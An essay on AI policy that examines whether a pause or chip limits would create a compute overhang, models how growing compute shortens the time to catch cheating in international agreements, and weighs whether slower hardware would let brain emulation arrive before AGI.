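Some opponents of a pause argue that it would replace steady progress with a standstill followed by a leap, giving safety researchers less time with the most advanced models and society less time to adjust. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* points out that this would happen only if the limit ended suddenly and laboratories could catch up to where they would have been without it. The limit could end suddenly if, for example, a court struck it down or a rival's advance alarmed the government. Raising the limit gradually would avoid a sudden end.

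Stein-Perlman expects AI progress to catch up only partly. Laboratories learn from each training run, so a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would go better if the same laboratory had done one of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year earlier. During a pause, laboratories would also lose revenue, user data, new investment and AI tools that could have helped their research. He does not know how much of the lost progress they would recover.

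In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for past cases in which an outside event interrupted a steady trend, and unusually rapid growth followed because an important input had kept improving. He searched several hundred graphs from 135 entries in a database of technology costs and production and 21 case studies of technological progress, but found no good example.

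| Technology | What interrupted progress | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | The Second World War | Very rapid gains from 1963 to 1965, not quite back to the old trend, then another pause |
| Optical cables | Technical difficulty: the next design needed three changes at once | Full return to the trend |
| Particle accelerators | Diminishing returns from each design | Rapid growth with each new design |
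| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition, 1920–1933 | Lower consumption than before the ban; no usable cost data |

Land speed records are the closest example of progress catching up after a pause. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft while nobody was breaking records on land, and the records rose quickly once private buyers could get the engines. But few people were trying to break them, and with more money someone might have built a jet car sooner. The pauses in optical cables and particle accelerators had technical causes, so they don't show what happens when a government lifts a restriction.

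In the online discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a commenter offered the interwar naval treaties as an example. The treaties restricted battleships until 1936, while aircraft kept improving, and the tonnage of the US navy grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger checked the data and found errors as large as a factor of ten. Taken at face value, the data showed a rebound for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. The war is also a more obvious reason to build warships than the end of a treaty, and Heninger kept his conclusion.

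He offers three explanations for the lack of rebounds. First, governments rarely lift a restriction completely. For example, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and adopted strict guidelines a year later. The rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. Second, a ban drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. Third, the input may stop improving when its main customer disappears, and AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips.

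Hundreds of graphs may include only a handful of real tests, because an outside interruption, an input that keeps improving and a full repeal seldom occur together. That would limit how much reassurance the search provides. The slow recovery of hard-drive prices after the 2011 floods fits Heninger's conclusion, but the floods interrupted production, so they would not have left a stock of unused drives. AI also responds to its main input more directly than most technologies do. A developer with ten times the chips can train a larger model by known methods and predict roughly how much better it will be.

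Heninger's third explanation would not apply if the rules restricted only training. Customers would still pay to use existing models, and companies would still buy chips to serve them. The companies could switch those chips to research once the restriction ended, so a training cap in a booming market is the policy most likely to leave a large overhang.

### A pause while chips accumulate

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what growing stocks of chips would do to an agreement between two countries. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to an AI system that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over that period:

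d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)<sup>*ε*</sup>

*K* is total compute and *x* is the share that goes to research on making AI more capable. The function *φ* describes how much AI helps with the research, and it rises tenfold over the period. Gan sets the research elasticity, *ε*, at one half, so four times as much research compute makes progress twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months, so research speed doubles every year, not counting the help from AI. At full speed, with half of all compute going to this research, the whole period takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project.

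The equation shows how much of a pause would turn into delay. If research stops for *d* months at the start of the period while compute keeps growing, it resumes 2<sup>*d*/12</sup> times as fast as it would have begun. The development still to come then takes

12 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1.83 × 2<sup>−*d*/12</sup>) months

| Length of pause | Development time afterwards | Delay if chips accumulate | Delay if compute stops growing during the pause |
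|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 24 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 36 months |

A one-year pause in research would delay the end of the period by only about five months, and development afterwards would be much more rushed. Stopping chip production as well would more than double the delay. These estimates assume that compute grows faster than the 2.5-fold a year measured for chip sales. If compute grew at about that rate, doubling every nine months, and the full-speed period still took 18 months, a one-year pause would cause a delay of 6.7 months.

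Governments could prevent the rebound without stopping production by continuing to control how companies use their chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same model, considers a pause after which research resumes with only the compute it would have had on the original schedule, while companies use the extra chips to serve customers. Every later milestone is delayed by exactly the length of the pause. This works only if the limits on use continue after the pause officially ends.

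### How long an agreement could last

Gan's main concern is cheating. Suppose the leading country and a follower six months behind both pause, and the follower secretly resumes. It advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader, which closes about 11 percent of the gap each month. If it starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, it has more compute and needs 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7, so the leader has less than half as long to discover the breach and respond, even though the gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

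A shorter warning time calls for more intensive inspections. In the model, inspectors uncover secret research at an average rate of *m* times a month, and they can deter the follower only if

*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

where *w* is the follower's catch-up time in months. Both countries pay for the inspections, and neither will pay for a rate above 0.056 a month, because beyond that point the agreement costs more than it is worth to them. The two conditions conflict once *w* falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If compute doubled every three months, it would happen after 10.9 months. Inspections at half the price would extend the agreement to nearly 32 months, while inspections at double the price would rule it out from the start.

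More evenly matched countries have less time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the assumed cost of inspection.

In this model, the catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows during the pause. A verified stop to chip production would keep the catch-up time constant, and slower compute growth would make it shrink more slowly. This is a reason to limit production whether or not the limits delay AGI by themselves, because they could give the parties to an agreement on AI research more time to catch anyone who cheats.

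The specific dates deserve little weight. Gan says there is no evidence on how much the two governments value survival and control, and the model assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same pace during the pause. It also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the frozen leader, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first if it restarted on schedule after 36 months. The general result is more robust, because the time to respond shrinks in every version of the model that has any to begin with.

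Forethought calculates that under Plan A, compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Under the earlier rule that every tenfold increase in compute gives a fivefold speed-up, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The rule is a rough estimate, and it is less reliable when extended across a 10,000-fold increase. Some experiments and training runs may take days however many chips are available.

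Forethought leans towards the opposite order, in which governments first stop companies from adding compute and building chip factories, then let AI improve slowly through better software. If that went badly, governments could allow more chips later, whereas taking chips away would meet fierce resistance from their owners. The disadvantages are that secret projects can get hold of algorithms more easily than hardware, and that large models which reason in readable text are probably safer than more efficient ones whose reasoning people cannot follow.

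## Would slower hardware change whether AGI or brain emulation comes first?

If a chip limit delayed AGI for long enough, brain emulation might arrive before it. Gwern expected the opposite effect in *Slowing Moore's Law*, which he wrote in 2012 and has revised since.

Gwern took his estimates of the computing power an emulation needs from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The estimates range from 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second for a coarse model of the brain's network to 10<sup>43</sup> for a model that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. If the trend at the time continued, supercomputers would reach the lower figure by 2019 and the higher one by 2111.

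De novo AGI might need as much computing power as brain emulation if its methods were as inefficient as an emulated brain's. But it might need far less, because people could find efficient algorithms that evolution never used. Gwern concluded that powerful hardware favours emulation and mathematical insight favours de novo AGI. If so, slower hardware would make emulation less likely to come first, and slower software research would make de novo AGI less likely to come first. Slowing both might delay emulation and AGI without changing which comes first.

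Slower hardware would delay brain emulation more if the emulation had to be more detailed. If hardware had improved at half the expected rate from 2012, supercomputers would have reached 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second in 2026 instead of 2019, a delay of seven years. They would reach 10<sup>43</sup> in 2210 instead of 2111, a delay of 99 years.

Gwern did not try to show that governments should do this, and he said people disagree about whether emulation is desirable. He also expected any real system to blend the two routes. For example, engineers might build a large neural network from scans of human brains, then replace the parts they understood with simpler programs. This would need less computing power than a full emulation and fewer new ideas than a design from scratch.

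### Berglas's ban on faster chips

Anthony Berglas had already proposed making it illegal to build faster computer chips, but he wanted to stop AI altogether. He argued that once researchers got close to AI, a small team of programmers anywhere could finish building it, whereas nobody can make advanced chips in a garage. He compared chips to plutonium, which governments control because building a bomb is fairly easy for someone who has enough of it.

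Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, report that Berglas also wanted to make new processors less powerful and destroy existing ones, because he thought computers would soon match the human brain. He later told them he no longer believed that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy were sceptical too, and knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a technology with so many uses.

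Berglas thought a shortage of chips would hold back any kind of AI, while Gwern thought clever algorithms might need only a few. So far Berglas's assumption has held up better, since the most capable systems have come from laboratories with enormous numbers of chips.

### Trading hardware for software

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that faster hardware would probably be bad for safety because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and leave less time to learn how to control it. Hardware can also partly replace skill, so less capable programmers could succeed, perhaps with brute-force methods they did not understand well.

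Katja Grace of AI Impacts illustrates the trade-off between hardware and software with indifference curves, which economists use to show combinations that are equally good. On a graph with hardware on one axis and software on the other, a curve can join all the combinations that play Go equally well. The curve slopes downwards because a better program can reach the same strength on a weaker computer. If AGI has a curve like this, slower hardware delays it until researchers find algorithms good enough to make up the difference.

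The curve for emulation would have a much sharper corner. A laboratory needs enough hardware to run the model, but beyond that point more chips can't replace a missing map of the brain. As a first approximation,

emulation date = latest of (hardware ready, brain scanned, neurons understood)

Slower hardware therefore delays emulation only if hardware would otherwise be the last of the three to arrive.

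### Mapping a brain

A connectome is a map of all the connections between an animal's neurons. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, photograph them under a microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes.

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. In September 2026, HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*). The map contains more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, and took about ten years to make.

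The mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. Reviewers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human piece.

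The cost of mapping brains has fallen quickly, however. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects a further large drop and says the work could now take about five years and cost about $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. The proposed savings come from better tracing software, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and a gel that swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it.

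| Brain | Neurons | Cost at $100 per neuron | Cost at $1.43 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male fruit fly, with nerve cord | 166,000 | $17 million | $240,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $100 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $123 billion |

The lower price is a projection, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet. A human brain also has more tissue per neuron, so the cost would probably be higher than the figure in the table. Scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 current electron microscopes. An advanced one costs between $500,000 and $10 million to set up, so the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

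### From a map to a working brain

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of how they behave. Shortly after the fly connectome came out, the developer Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of it to the video game DOOM. The simulated neurons received signals from the screen, and their activity moved the player and fired the gun. But Wormuth had chosen which cells controlled which commands, as IlSoftware.it points out, so the experiment did not reproduce how a fly controls its body.

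To learn how neurons behave, researchers have to record them in a living animal. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain, usually too slowly to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will permanently rule out complete recordings of a human brain. A human emulation would therefore need rules, learned from smaller animals, that predict a neuron's behavior from its shape, connections and chemistry. Scientists don't yet have those rules and disagree about how much detail an emulation must include.

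The worm C. elegans is the best evidence that hardware isn't the main obstacle to brain emulation. It has only 302 neurons, and a phone could run a fairly detailed model of them. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, and chips have improved rapidly in that time. Simulations now reproduce some of its basic behaviour, but none comes close to a complete emulation, because researchers still don't know enough about the worm's biology.

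More funding for brain emulation might change whether it arrives before AGI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. If governments held back AGI for a long time, some AGI researchers and investors might move to emulation.

### The computing power an emulation needs

Computers can already run crude models the size of a human brain. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues reported a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K supercomputer. A later simulation, the Digital Twin Brain, had 86 billion neurons and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics chips. Neither copied an individual's wiring. The Digital Twin Brain's wiring was estimated from medical scans, and it had 47.8 trillion connections, whereas a real brain has 100 trillion or more.

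In late 2025, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer ran a more biologically detailed simulation of a mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told SciTechDaily in *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* that such simulations run effectively given enough computing power. He is also one of the researchers behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, which describes the lack of data as a more fundamental limit than hardware.

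Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, depending on whether the model treats each neuron as a single point or divides it into five parts. If human neurons need about the same, simulating a human brain would take up to 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, which fewer than 200 H100s could supply at peak speed. But it would also take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, which would fill about 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. The chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough to keep up, which the estimate doesn't account for.

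A cluster of that size is small compared with the largest AI data centres. A tax that doubled the cluster's price would add hundreds of millions of dollars to a project whose scan might cost more than $100 billion. So for a model at this level of detail, the hardware will almost certainly be ready before the scan and the necessary biological knowledge.

Hardware could still be the last requirement for emulation to be met if an emulation had to include much more detail. At the roadmap's upper limit of 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP per second, an emulation would need about 10<sup>21</sup> times the computing power of all the AI chips running at the end of 2025. Slower hardware would then delay emulation a great deal, as Gwern argued, but emulation would be so far off that AGI would very probably come first anyway.

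### How slower hardware would affect the order

The effect on the order depends on what each route is waiting for.

| AGI waits for | Emulation waits for | Effect of slower hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Hardware | Emulation becomes less likely to come first |
| Hardware | Hardware | Delays both; the order could shift either way |
| Ideas | Scans and biology | Little change |
| Hardware | Scans and biology | Emulation becomes more likely to come first |

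The first row gives Gwern's argument. The last row fits the evidence in 2026 better, because AI laboratories are short of chips while emulation researchers are short of data. Slower hardware would therefore shift the odds towards emulation, contrary to what Gwern expected, but probably not by enough to change which comes first.

Suppose AGI would arrive in 2032 and a human emulation in 2055. Both dates are invented, but Asimov Press does expect the first human emulation within a few decades and not in the next few years. The AI Futures Model predicts a nine-year delay for the Automated Coder if compute stops growing in 2027. A delay of that length would push AGI to 2041, still 14 years before emulation. To reverse the order, a chip limit would have to delay AGI by more than 23 years without delaying emulation, which would take something like a lasting, worldwide tenfold cut in compute. If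 AGI were instead expected around 2050, a delay of several years might be enough.

A limit on computing that slowed AI would also slow emulation somewhat. Replacing human proofreaders with AI accounts for most of the expected fall in the cost of mapping a mouse brain, and the team that mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain used thousands of Google's AI chips to trace its neurons. Tracing software is tiny compared with a frontier language model, so a rule that restricted only the largest training runs would barely affect it. A general shortage of chips and storage would slow emulation more. Uncompressed images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, although compression could shrink them about a hundredfold.

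The third row applies if Steven Byrnes is right that AGI needs an undiscovered algorithm and very few chips. AGI would still have an advantage, because emulation research could reveal how the brain learns before anyone had mapped a whole human brain. Engineers could then build the learning method without copying a person. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison that working out aerodynamics and building a Boeing 747 is much easier than enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers. On the other side, they note that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. But even copying a brain requires a good deal of understanding, because a scan doesn't show everything its neurons do.

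### Would it be better if emulation came first?

Bostrom gives three reasons in *Superintelligence* why emulation might be the safer route. People would understand an emulation's abilities better than those of an artificial design, it would start with human motives, and the transition might be slower. But he warns that brain research might first produce an AI that uses some of the brain's methods without having human motives. If emulation did come first, AGI would still arrive later, so people would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

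Grace doubts that the transition would be slower. Progress in emulation could be unusually abrupt, because a nearly finished emulation may be useless, while a finished one could do a person's work and be copied. She cautions that long chains of argument like these can be brittle.

As with AGI, scarce hardware would make the transition more gradual. If each emulation needs 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes and a typical AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, like an H100, the chips running at the end of 2025 could hold only about 500 to 1,000 emulated people. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that a small group of trustworthy emulated researchers, running faster than real time, could use their head start to work on making AGI safe. Each of them would need more chips than an emulation running at normal speed, so a strict hardware limit would reduce their head start.
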